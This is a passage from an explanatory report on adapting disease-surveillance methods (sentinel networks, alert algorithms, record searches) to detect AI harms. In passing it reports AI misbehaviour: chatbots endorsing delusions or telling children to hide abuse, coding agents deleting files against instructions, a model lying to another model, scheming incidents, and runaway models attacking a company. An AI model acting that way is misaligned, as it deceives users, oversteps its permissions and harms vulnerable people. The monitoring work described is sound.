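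The information method did best, particularly for small networks, and random selection did slightly better than density. This is because influenza rises and falls together in Houston, San Antonio, Austin and Dallas, so adding a second city provides little new information. In an invented example, a Houston clinic explains 50% of the variation in hospitalisations, a Dallas clinic 48% and a rural clinic 20%. If Houston and Dallas together explain 52%, and Houston and the rural clinic 62%, the rural clinic is the better second choice, even though it explains far less than the Dallas clinic on its own. Only two of the first ten sites that the method actually chose were in major population centres.

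Scarpino and colleagues designed networks with data from 2001 to 2007 and tested them on data from 2008, to check that the method wasn't just fitting the past. The information method still outperformed the others for almost all network sizes. Its advantage stopped growing at around 100 providers, probably because the model had only 222 weeks of data and had begun to fit noise.

The study also treated Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from people's searches, as one more provider. The algorithm chose Google Flu Trends first, and that source alone outperformed the real Texas network of 2008. Adding well-chosen clinics then raised the explained variation by a third and halved the unexplained part, which implies an increase from about 60% to about 80%. These clinics were in non-urban areas and differed from the ones the algorithm chose without Google's data. This is the most useful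 result for AI monitoring because it suggests choosing human observers after checking what the software already covers.

A sentinel network for AI harms can't run the algorithm yet, because the algorithm needs a long record of the outcome it is meant to predict. A newer method in *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation* also needs historical outbreak data. Collecting 222 weeks of data on AI harms would take more than four years, and the products would change many times in that period. Until then, organisers would have to apply the principle by judgment. A chatbot update reaches every city at about the same time, so a spread of ages, languages, products and settings probably matters more than a spread of locations. For example, a tenth psychiatric unit whose patients mostly use ChatGPT would add less than a first helpline for older people.

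The best sites for tracking a known harm may be the wrong sites for noticing a new one. Scarpino and colleagues favored providers whose reports helped predict a statewide total. A clinic that serves a small immigrant community would rank low by that measure, yet it might be the only place where anyone sees harm from a chatbot that gives bad advice in that community's language. A network meant to catch such harms should reserve some places for sites that serve groups nobody else observes.

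### Friends as early detectors

Influenza passes between people, so people with many contacts tend to catch it early. Public health agencies rarely know who those people are. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, got round this by asking randomly chosen people to name friends, and then monitoring the friends. Named friends have more friends than average, because someone with ten friends has ten chances of being named and someone with two has only two. If μ is the average number of friends in the population and σ² is the variance:

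Average number of friends of a named friend = μ + σ²/μ

If half the people in a population have two friends each and the other half have ten, the mean μ is 6 and the variance σ² is 16. A named friend then has 8.7 friends on average.

They tried the method at Harvard College in the autumn of 2009, when H1N1 influenza was spreading. They followed 319 randomly chosen students and 425 students whom members of that group had named as friends. The epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends than in the random group based on medical diagnoses (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6), but only 3.2 days earlier based on symptoms that students reported by email. The larger figure is based on only about 60 cases, the 8% of the sample whom medical staff diagnosed with influenza.

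Christakis and Fowler repeated the analysis using only the data available on each day, to check whether the lead could have been detected in time to serve as a warning. The friends' lead in diagnoses became statistically significant on day 16, 46 days before the estimated peak. Self-rated popularity would have been simpler to collect, but it gave no significant lead.

*Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compared friends with random people and with the best-connected people as sentinels. For diseases that spread slowly, the best-connected people gave the earliest and most accurate information about an outbreak's start and peak, so friends are not always the best choice. But the best-connected people could mislead an agency that wanted to know how much illness there was overall.

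For most AI harms the method offers no obvious advantage. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, for example, popular people had no particular reason to receive it first. The method might work for harms that spread socially, such as an app for making fake nude images that pupils recommend to each other, or prompts that circulate among people who believe they have awakened a chatbot. Christakis and Fowler suggested in 2010 that the method could extend to psychological and informational contagions. They later tested it on the spread of Twitter hashtags, with Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues, in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (2014).

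### The chance of at least one report

However well an organiser chooses the sites, a small network will miss rare harms. The calculation starts with one exposed person in one week. The harm happens to that person with probability r, and if it does, the site notices and reports it with probability q. The chance of a report about this person is therefore rq, and the chance of no report is 1 − rq. A network of n sites with m exposed people each has nm such chances. If they are independent, the probability that none of them leads to a report is (1 − rq) multiplied by itself nm times. So:

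Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − rq)^(nm)

Take an invented network of 100 clinics, each of which sees 50 chatbot users a week. If the harm affects one user in 10,000 per week and the clinics report half of cases, rq is 0.00005 and nm is 5,000. The chance of at least one report is 22% in one week. Over eight weeks, with 40,000 chances, it is 86%. The same network does much worse with rarer harms:

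| Harm rate per person per week | Expected reports per week | Chance in one week | Chance in eight weeks | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 18% | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 2% | 12% |

To detect a harm at the bottom of the table, organisers would need a far larger network or some other source of data. For harms in the middle rows, they can often raise q more cheaply than n. Raising q from 50% to 100% with a routine question about chatbots would help as much as recruiting another 100 clinics.

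The formula also helps interpret an absence of reports. If a network receives no reports from N exposures, rates above roughly 3/(qN) are unlikely, because they would have produced at least one report 95% of the time. For the invented network, twelve weeks without a report from 60,000 exposures would make a rate above one in 10,000 unlikely. But this relies on knowing q. If the clinics actually report only 10% of cases, the same absence of reports is compatible with a rate of one in 2,000. Organisers could estimate q by auditing records at a few sites.

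Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose q is 50% because half the clinics always ask about chatbots and the other half never do. This barely changes the chance of detecting a harm spread evenly across all the clinics. But if the harm occurs at just one clinic, that chance can't exceed 50%, however long the network runs.

One report may also mean little if the harm already occurs at some background rate. A network large enough to detect that a harm exists can still be much too small to detect an increase in it. Suppose the same network normally receives two reports every eight weeks, and then the true rate doubles. If the network raises an alarm at five or more reports, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal eight-week periods but detect the doubling only 37% of the time. With 1,000 clinics instead of 100, and an alarm at 28 reports, the false alarm rate is about the same and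 the chance of detection is 98%.

### Clinics, schools, helplines and hospitals

The next table applies the formula to four kinds of site. All the inputs are invented.

| Network and harm | Weekly exposures per site | Harm rate | Share reported | One week | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 psychiatric emergency services: delusions that a chatbot endorsed | 40 new patients who use chatbots | 1 in 2,000 | 70% | 24% | 89% |
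| 100 schools: fake sexual images of a pupil | 800 pupils | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 15% | 72% |
| 10 fraud helplines: money lost to a cloned voice | 1,000 calls | 1 in 5,000 | 30% | 45% | 99% |
| 30 hospitals: AI misreads a scan and delays treatment | 2,000 scans | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 26% | 91% |

A small network of psychiatric services can be useful even though it sees few people, because those people are already ill. For the same reason, its counts are a poor guide to the risk for the average chatbot user. The share of cases that get reported depends on what staff ask. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, for what purpose, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. Staff need to ask relatives the same questions. The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's case report arrived with a fever, a racing heart, confusion and a week without sleep. Doctors investigated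 her physical health extensively, but they learned about the chatbot from her parents.

A school knows exactly how many pupils it has, so it has a good denominator. But pupils often hide fake images of classmates from teachers, so the share reported would be low. Reports would also arrive in clusters, because someone who makes a fake image of one classmate may make several more. People who call a helpline have already decided to talk about the problem, but the same victim may call more than once. The helpline also lacks a denominator, because it doesn't know how many people received a fraudulent call and hung up.

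Hospitals can count every scan the software reads, but an incorrect reading looks much like a correct one until the patient gets worse. If radiologists reread a random sample without seeing the software's answer, they would find errors that nobody had complained about. Hospitals that use the same software share its faults, so thirty hospitals with one supplier provide less varied information than thirty with several suppliers among them. However, a shared fault is more likely to reach at least one hospital that checks carefully.

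### What clinicians have already noticed

Clinicians noticed chatbot-related psychosis without a sentinel network. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people hospitalised that year after losing touch with reality because of AI. Joseph Pierre, a professor of psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has seen a handful of cases, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. One was a woman who had used a chatbot heavily for several sleepless days and became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself.

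Sakata's twelve patients are enough to justify an investigation, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many patients he saw or how many people in the area use chatbots. Sakata has also worked at UCSF, so some of his patients may be Pierre's as well, and adding the two counts could count them twice. The counts also don't establish cause, and the psychiatrists in The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* caution against saying that chatbots cause psychosis.

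Journalists have gathered more accounts of this kind. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises reporting by The New York Times, which heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists whose experiences were overwhelmingly negative. A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, did provide a denominator, with two cases among about 30 people she evaluated in 2025. That is 7%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%. People evaluated by a forensic psychiatrist are also very different from other chatbot users.

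In the largest survey, the American Psychological Association questioned 1,242 licensed US psychologists online in April 2026. Particle.news' *Psychologists Report Widespread Patient Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health* reports that 77% had patients who discussed using chatbots for purposes such as emotional support, diagnosis or companionship. Among psychologists whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship, 15% said that patients had developed delusional thinking associated with it, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Psychologists also saw benefits, with 68% observing that patients felt supported or validated and 41% saying that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, according to PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*.

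The 15% is a share of psychologists, not patients, and it depends heavily on how many patients each psychologist has. If 0.3% of patients developed such delusions, the detection formula gives a psychologist with 50 patients a 14% chance of seeing at least one case, and a psychologist with 200 patients a 45% chance. The survey could therefore produce a higher percentage next year just because psychologists with more patients answered it.

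Surveys also disagree about much simpler facts. The Society of Digital Psychiatry collected 97 responses in January and February 2026, and only a third of respondents had encountered patients using AI for mental health purposes, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. The American Psychological Association's figure was 77%, although members of a digital psychiatry society might be expected to notice AI use more often than other clinicians. Question wording probably explains some of the gap, and the Society's small sample may too.

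Health system records can at least supply a denominator. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found 28 patients with AI psychosis among 215,712, or about one in 7,700, but this count includes only patients whose clinicians had mentioned a chatbot in their records.

Turning the psychologists' survey into a sentinel network would require few new systems. Each week, the same 1,242 people could report how many patients they saw, how many of those used chatbots, and how many of the chatbot users had a new delusion involving a chatbot, entering zero when there were none. If each psychologist saw 20 chatbot users a week, and the harm rate and reporting probability were the same as in the 100-clinic example, the chance of at least one report in a given week would be 71%. The hard part would be persuading them to keep reporting, since ILINet loses members even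 though they only have to enter a few numbers.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Clinics and schools usually see harm after a product has reached the public. An observer inside the developer might notice a problem earlier, including in unreleased models. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

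The six-person METR team has Anthropic equipment, office space and internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes their access as similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

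METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require redactions in certain categories, and it decides what falls within them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

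An early test came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work started in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

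*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review, drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed this entire review, but it redacted nothing. Evaluators with deeper access learn more confidential information, so more of their evidence may be unpublishable even when the company has less power over publication.

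Redaction matters because readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for such trust, because evaluators have no settled methods to apply and safety standards can't develop from judgments that others can't inspect. IT之家 mentions other critics who see possible conflicts of interest like those in financial auditing and want stronger government oversight. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator, METR is at Anthropic with the company's agreement. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

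METR's staff are skilled observers, but METR is not yet a sentinel site because it has published one-off assessments of risk rather than counts of specified events on a schedule. Its staff also work inside a company, where they could examine a classifier's error rate but, like the classifier, would miss harm that happens offline. Still, much of the data needed for regular counts exists. When METR helped investigate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by runaway OpenAI models, its staff read thousands of logs.

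An embedded team could publish monthly counts of the logs and internal incident reports it reviewed, and of the cases in which a model exceeded its permissions. These counts would reveal much less to competitors than the evidence behind a research assessment would. METR's right to disclose redactions would be especially valuable here, because readers could distinguish a month with no incidents from a month in which Anthropic withheld the number.

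## Syndromic surveillance from health records, helplines and complaints

Organisers have to recruit sentinel sites and keep them reporting, but psychiatric services, helplines and regulators already record much of what a network would collect, in notes and complaint files they keep for other reasons. Syndromic surveillance can use this text as it stands. Software counts certain words each day, compares the count with recent days, and alerts someone if it is unusually high. Nobody fills in an extra form, but the count depends on what people happen to mention and staff happen to write down.

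### From an emergency visit to an alert

Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, describe syndromic surveillance in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Each morning, emergency departments send the health department a record of every visit from the day before. Each record gives the time, the patient's age, sex and home zip code, and the main complaint as staff typed it. Software searches the complaint for key words, assigns the visit to a syndrome such as influenza-like illness, and counts the day's visits for each syndrome.

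Choosing the indicator involves a compromise between detecting small increases and detecting them early. The nine departments in the study averaged 60 respiratory visits and two pneumonia hospitalisations a day. Four extra pneumonia patients would triple the usual number, while four extra respiratory visits would be indistinguishable from normal variation. But someone admitted with pneumonia may have been coughing for days, so the rarer indicator tends to come later.

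The software then needs a rule for what counts as unusual. A common one is C2, from the Early Aberration Reporting System, which became the CDC's standard system after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It works as follows:

1. Take the daily counts from nine days ago to three days ago, which makes seven days.
2. Calculate their mean and standard deviation.
3. Raise an alert if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

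Suppose the seven counts are 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5 and 5. The mean is 5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 10, and dividing by six and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.29.

Threshold = 5 + (3 × 1.29) = 8.9

A count of 9 therefore triggers an alert and a count of 8 does not.

C2 skips the two most recent days so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise the baseline. If both of those days had counts of 8, a baseline from the latest seven days would give a threshold of 11.5, and today's count of 9 would not trigger an alert.

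The standard rule often needs adjusting. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* describes New York City's version, which adjusts for the total number of emergency visits so that a busy day does not look like an outbreak. The city also sets the minimum standard deviation at 1 instead of 0.2. After seven days with no cases, a single case triggers an alert if the minimum is 0.2, but it takes three if the minimum is 1. This difference matters for rare events, including most AI harms, which would produce many days with no cases at any one hospital.

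An alert is only a reason to investigate. Staff can read the complaints behind the count, check whether a hospital has changed how it records visits, and phone the department. *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* describes a surveillance system that texts each alert to named staff in the county concerned. England's public health agency assesses the risk behind each statistical alarm and acts on a minority of them.

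### False alarms and missed outbreaks

Using two standard deviations instead of three would lower the threshold in the example to 7.6, so a count of 8 would raise an alarm. If counts follow a bell curve and there is no outbreak, a count at least three standard deviations above the true mean occurs about one day in 740. C2 raises false alarms much more often because it estimates the mean and standard deviation from only seven days of counts. Its false alarm rate is about one day in 65 at three standard deviations and one day in 18 at two.

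Agencies watch many counts at once, so one false alarm per count every two months can mean many false alarms each day. England's agency analyses more than 12,000 series a day, as Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) report in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*. On the same assumptions, C2 would produce about 185 false alarms a day across those series at the higher threshold and about 660 at the lower one.

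A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more outbreaks. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* tested C2 on 64 smaller, loosely clustered outbreaks. C2 detected 55 of them when set to give a false alarm about every three weeks, but only seven when set to give one about every four months. Better statistical methods can reduce the number missed. At the stricter setting, one version of the hidden Markov model, which estimates whether each day belongs to a normal or an outbreak period, detected 60.

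C2 is particularly bad at slow rises, because the baseline rises with the cases. If the daily count in the example goes from 5 to 7 and stays there, it never reaches 8.9, and within ten days C2 treats 7 as normal. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, suits this situation better because it adds up small excesses from day to day:

S today = S yesterday + (count − expected count) / standard deviation − k

If the result is negative, S goes back to zero. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin* uses a version that signals when S exceeds 2. With an expected count of 5, a standard deviation of 1.29 and k set at 1, each day with a count of 7 adds 0.55 to S, so the alarm comes on the fourth day. The average improvement over C2 is smaller than this example suggests. In *Using decision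 fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, 47% of an outbreak's cases had occurred by the time CUSUM detected it, compared with 52% for C2.

CUSUM also depends on a reliable expected count. If twice as many patients use chatbots this year, a steady rise in chatbot-related visits may reflect only that growth, but CUSUM would still signal.

Jackson and colleagues ran one of the larger tests of such algorithms. They added 310 simulated outbreak patterns to real King County counts and set each algorithm to average one alert per 100 days. C2 detected 39% of the outbreaks. A regression model that adjusted for weekdays, months, holidays and long-term trends did best, detecting 54%. Even this model missed the surge 16% of the time when visits for influenza-like illness doubled from 35 to 70 in a day. None of the algorithms reliably detected small or slowly growing outbreaks.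 They mostly detected large, sudden surges, which Jackson and colleagues think an astute clinician would be likely to notice anyway.

Noufaily and colleagues also measured how much sooner an agency could detect an outbreak, by simulating outbreaks of about three weeks in data resembling English emergency visits, doctors' consultations and helpline calls. RAMMIE, a regression method that the English agency uses for daily data, typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the other methods that raised few false alarms. It raised false alarms on 4.7% of days without such an outbreak. The most cautious method, Farrington Flexible, raised them on 1.9% of days but was more likely to miss an outbreak altogether. C2 raised them on 16.6% of days, but this figure probably makes it look worse than it is, because Noufaily and colleagues applied it to seven-day running totals. These totals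 overlap from one day to the next, which makes the baseline look steadier than it is.

The two- or three-day lead is over other software. Neither study tested whether an alert would come before a phone call from a worried doctor, the comparison that matters most when choosing between software and a sentinel network.

### Why Google Flu Trends failed

These algorithms can run on any daily count. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?*, for example, applied C2 to the number of news reports about a disease in a given country. Google's Flu Trends service used people's searches to try to estimate influenza before the CDC's figures came out. It outperformed the real Texas sentinel network of 2008.

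Google compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's records of influenza-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance. The match was initially 97% accurate. But with 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points to match, many queries will fit by chance or because they follow the same season as influenza. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. Google's flu-tracking service then missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

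Google revised the model that year, and it began to overestimate influenza instead of underestimating it. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports that by February 2013 it was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for influenza-like illness that the CDC reported. It overestimated in 100 of the 108 weeks between late August 2011 and the start of September 2013. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause than news coverage of a bad influenza season, which can make healthy people search for symptoms but can't easily explain two years of overestimates. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for "fever" or "cough". Both changes could lead someone with a cold to search for influenza.

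A simple projection from the CDC's older figures had 36% less error than Flu Trends. Combining the two gave 52% less error than Flu Trends alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Google stopped publishing its estimates in August 2015 and announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would give the data to institutions specialising in infectious disease. It told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy.

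Researchers then built ARGO, which combines searches with the CDC's past figures. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* describes a version for Latin America that recalculates the weight of each search term every week from the latest two years of data, so a term's weight falls if news coverage makes it less informative. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* added electronic health records and found that ARGO outperformed Flu Trends at the state level. *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* introduces a later version that also uses the connections between related searches.

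ARGO works because doctors keep supplying the CDC with counts that can be used to correct its estimates. No equivalent series exists for AI harms. An agency could count searches for "AI psychosis", but it could not tell if the searches had begun to follow the news. The counts would also have the problem that undermined Flu Trends, because a chatbot company changes what its users search for and report when it adds a crisis message or a complaint button.

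### The Danish psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University ran the best-known search of health records for chatbot harm (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard). The search used records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. The records contained more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025.

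*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a search of patient notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, such as "ChatGBT" and "chatboot". To find misspellings, the researchers had asked ChatGPT how people usually misspell its name. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in eleven. Six had suicidal thoughts that the chatbot appeared to worsen, or had asked it about methods of self-harm, and five had used it to count calories in ways that aggravated an eating disorder. The search also found constructive uses, such as 32 patients using chatbots to learn about their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company.

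About 30% of the patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot had a potentially harmful experience. This share is the search's positive predictive value, and it is high for software that only matched words. The search also reduced ten million notes to 181, which two people can read in a few days.

The sensitivity of this search of patient notes is unknown and probably very low. Clinicians in the region did not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case entered the data only if the patient mentioned chatbot use and someone recorded it. If, hypothetically, 10% of the patients had used a chatbot at some point, that would be 5,400 people, and the notes mentioned chatbot use for only 126 of them, or 2.3%. The 38 cases amount to about one patient in 1,400, but this is not an estimate of the risk of harm, since most harmed patients may be missing from the count. The notes also do not show that chatbots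 caused the deterioration, because these patients were already ill and might have got worse anyway.

The choice of search terms also affects the results. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the study that found 28 cases at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, searched for terms including "AI" as well as "ChatGPT". "ChatGPT" was the matching term for 15 of the 28, so a search for it alone would probably have missed the other 13. But the broader search also found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. Someone can believe that an AI has implanted thoughts in his head without ever having used a chatbot. Three raters had to read the notes to separate the two groups.

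Both studies are weaker evidence about trends than about totals. The Danish notes showed a clear increase in potentially harmful chatbot use, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of it to clinicians' growing awareness of the technology. At Vanderbilt, most cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But more than half of the study's months came after the release, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so a majority of cases would be expected in that period even if GPT-4o were no more harmful than earlier models.

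Doctors are about to ask about chatbot use much more often. Shah and Morrin, like Østergaard, urge them to, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* offers a structured way to do it. This is good for patients, but it will steeply increase any count of notes. Suppose clinicians ask 1,000 patients in one quarter and find ten cases, then ask 3,000 in the next and find 24. The count has more than doubled, but the rate among patients who were asked has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. Hospitals can avoid this confusion by having staff record every time they ask, even when the patient answers no.

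The Danish and Vanderbilt studies were one-off reviews of old records. Running the same search every night and comparing the results with a baseline would turn it into syndromic surveillance. The software would not be difficult, but there may be too few notes for nightly counts. With 181 notes in 34 months, or about one every six days, a region would have to count by month, or several regions would have to pool their data.

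### Helpline notes

Childline, a UK children's helpline run by the charity NSPCC, receives somewhat more AI-related contacts. From April to September 2025, it held 367 counselling sessions that mentioned AI, chatbots or related terms, more than four times as many as in the same period a year earlier, according to *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin, 2026). More than half were about wellbeing, a category that includes suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Some children had used AI to rate their bodies or plan long fasts. Others described chatbots that discouraged them from telling a safe adult about abuse, or told them that what they had experienced was not abuse.

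The NSPCC gets its data on online platforms by searching the notes that counsellors write after sessions, whatever the session was mainly about. This is sensible because a child who calls about an eating disorder may mention a chatbot only in passing. But a mention of a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that it caused harm. One 12-year-old girl told Childline that ChatGPT had suggested she might have anxiety or depression, and a keyword search would count her session the same way as one in which a chatbot told a child to keep abuse secret. The fourfold rise could come from more harm, more children using chatbots, or counsellors starting to record the product's name.

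Childline's count of about two sessions a day is in the range where alert algorithms work best. In King County, the algorithms detected 62% to 85% of simulated outbreaks when the usual count was two a day, and 11% to 28% when the usual count was 60. If Childline's sessions varied randomly around two a day, the C2 algorithm would typically raise an alert at seven sessions in a day. A counsellor could read seven sets of notes in an hour and see whether the children had been using the same app.

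### Complaints to regulators

Consumer complaints are a much poorer source of information about psychological harm. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps complaints in a database, Consumer Sentinel, to guide law enforcement. FedScoop (2025), a news outlet covering government technology, obtained complaints through a public records request and reported a total of about 200 against major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. One accused OpenAI of keeping data indefinitely while claiming to delete it, and another was about private conversations exposed through shared links. Some were about poor customer service, and a few alleged that chatbots had joked about sexually assaulting children or produced antisemitic remarks. FedScoop had not verified the claims.

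Two hundred complaints is very few for products with hundreds of millions of users. People complain to a consumer regulator when they think a company has cheated them, and someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a cosmic truth to him does not feel cheated. A search for "ChatGPT" would therefore return mainly disputes about billing and data. An analyst looking for psychological harm would need to combine the company's name with words such as "hospital", "psychosis" or "my son". Complaints may be better suited to detecting fraud, since victims of voice-cloning scams know they have lost money and have a reason to report it to the authorities.

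### Public posts about misbehaving agents

Some AI harms do not lead anyone to seek medical care or call a helpline. If a coding agent deletes a user's files after being told not to, the user may instead post a screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users did not intend. Their software searched for the names of AI models and companies together with terms related to scheming. It kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, screened them, and scored the evidence out of nine. After the software removed duplicates, posts that scored five or more counted as incidents.

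A review of more than 183,000 transcripts identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved behaviour that was only related to scheming, such as openly disobeying an instruction, so not all 698 were cases of AI systems plotting in secret. One post was captioned "Opus lies to Gemini because it's refusing to transcribe a video", referring to models from Anthropic and Google.

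Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. If incidents had risen only because people were talking more about scheming, they should also have risen about 1.7-fold, so a factor of nearly three remains unexplained. Much of that could still come from people using agents more, or from users learning that a screenshot gets attention. To show that agents had become less reliable, Shaffer Shane and colleagues would need to know how many tasks the agents performed, and only the companies have that figure.

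The same project had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by the time Eastern Eye (2026) reported on it. Most came from software developers who used AI at work. A developer can read an agent's log and see that it ignored an instruction, but an accountant whose agent altered a spreadsheet without reporting the change may never find out. The feed is therefore probably fairly good for coding agents and poor for everything else. Posts are also easy to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that nobody can edit the text of a shared chat link, which makes links better evidence than screenshots, but a user can still provoke a model into misbehaving for an audience.

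### Search terms and false rises

The table suggests wording for each feed. Apart from the product names and general AI terms, nobody seems to have tested these combinations.

| Feed | Wording to search for | What could raise the count without more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric notes | "Chatbot", product names and misspellings, near "delusion", "suicidal" or "stopped medication" | Clinicians start asking every patient about chatbots |
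| Helpline notes | "AI" or "chatbot", near "told me not to tell", "fasting" or "self-harm" | A television story prompts children to mention chatbots, or counsellors start naming the product |
| Complaints to regulators | Company name, near "hospital", "psychosis", "my son" or "cloned voice" | A news article or campaign group links to the complaint form |
| Public posts | Model name, near "deleted", "ignored my instructions" or "lied", with a screenshot or chat link | A viral post leads people to share old screenshots |

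News coverage can affect all four feeds in the same week, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. If complaints, helpline calls and posts all double after a documentary, they may be one signal with one cause. News-based databases, by contrast, distort the timing and number of cases. The OECD monitor's entry on the Danish study is dated February 2026, although the study's most recent records were from June 2025, and it counts 38 patients as one incident. Running C2 on that monitor's daily counts would therefore measure when newspapers published.

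Analysts can often spot a false rise by skimming the underlying text, because people prompted by the news tend to describe events from months earlier. Correcting the count takes more work and requires other data.

### Privacy in record searches

The Danish search covered the notes of nearly 54,000 people to find 38 cases. The intrusion was slight for most patients, because only software scanned their notes. The two researchers read notes about 126 patients, 88 of whom turned out not to have been harmed. Broader search terms would find more cases but would also expose more people's notes to a reader. For example, a search for "AI" in psychiatric records could bring up thousands of notes unrelated to chatbots.

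One safeguard is to collect little data. The fields that Jackson and colleagues list for King County do not include a name. Even so, a 93-year-old man in a small zip code may be easy to identify, and the typed complaint can include identifying details. Another safeguard is to remove such details before researchers see the notes. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a project that searches anonymised records to see how often they mention chatbots and which groups of patients use them. The researchers will also review records of people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use contributed to their symptoms.

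Anonymity makes it harder to investigate alerts, which is the last step of syndromic surveillance. If seven anonymous patients in one week believe that a chatbot is a god, the agency can't ask them which product they used. Hospitals could resolve this by running the search themselves and sending out only the daily count of cases and the total number of patients. If an alert followed, hospital staff who already have access to the records would check the notes. Small counts could still identify patients if published. If the figures showed one case in a named town, a girl aged 13, her classmates might recognise her.

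Public posts raise different problems of privacy and consent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues remove usernames, display names and account numbers, and use only language models that do not keep the text for training. They also argue that people who post about a misbehaving agent want others to examine it. That seems fair for a developer who has lost files, but it is much less convincing for a mother who posts about her son's psychosis. The son never agreed to it, and anyone can find the original post by searching for a sentence from it.

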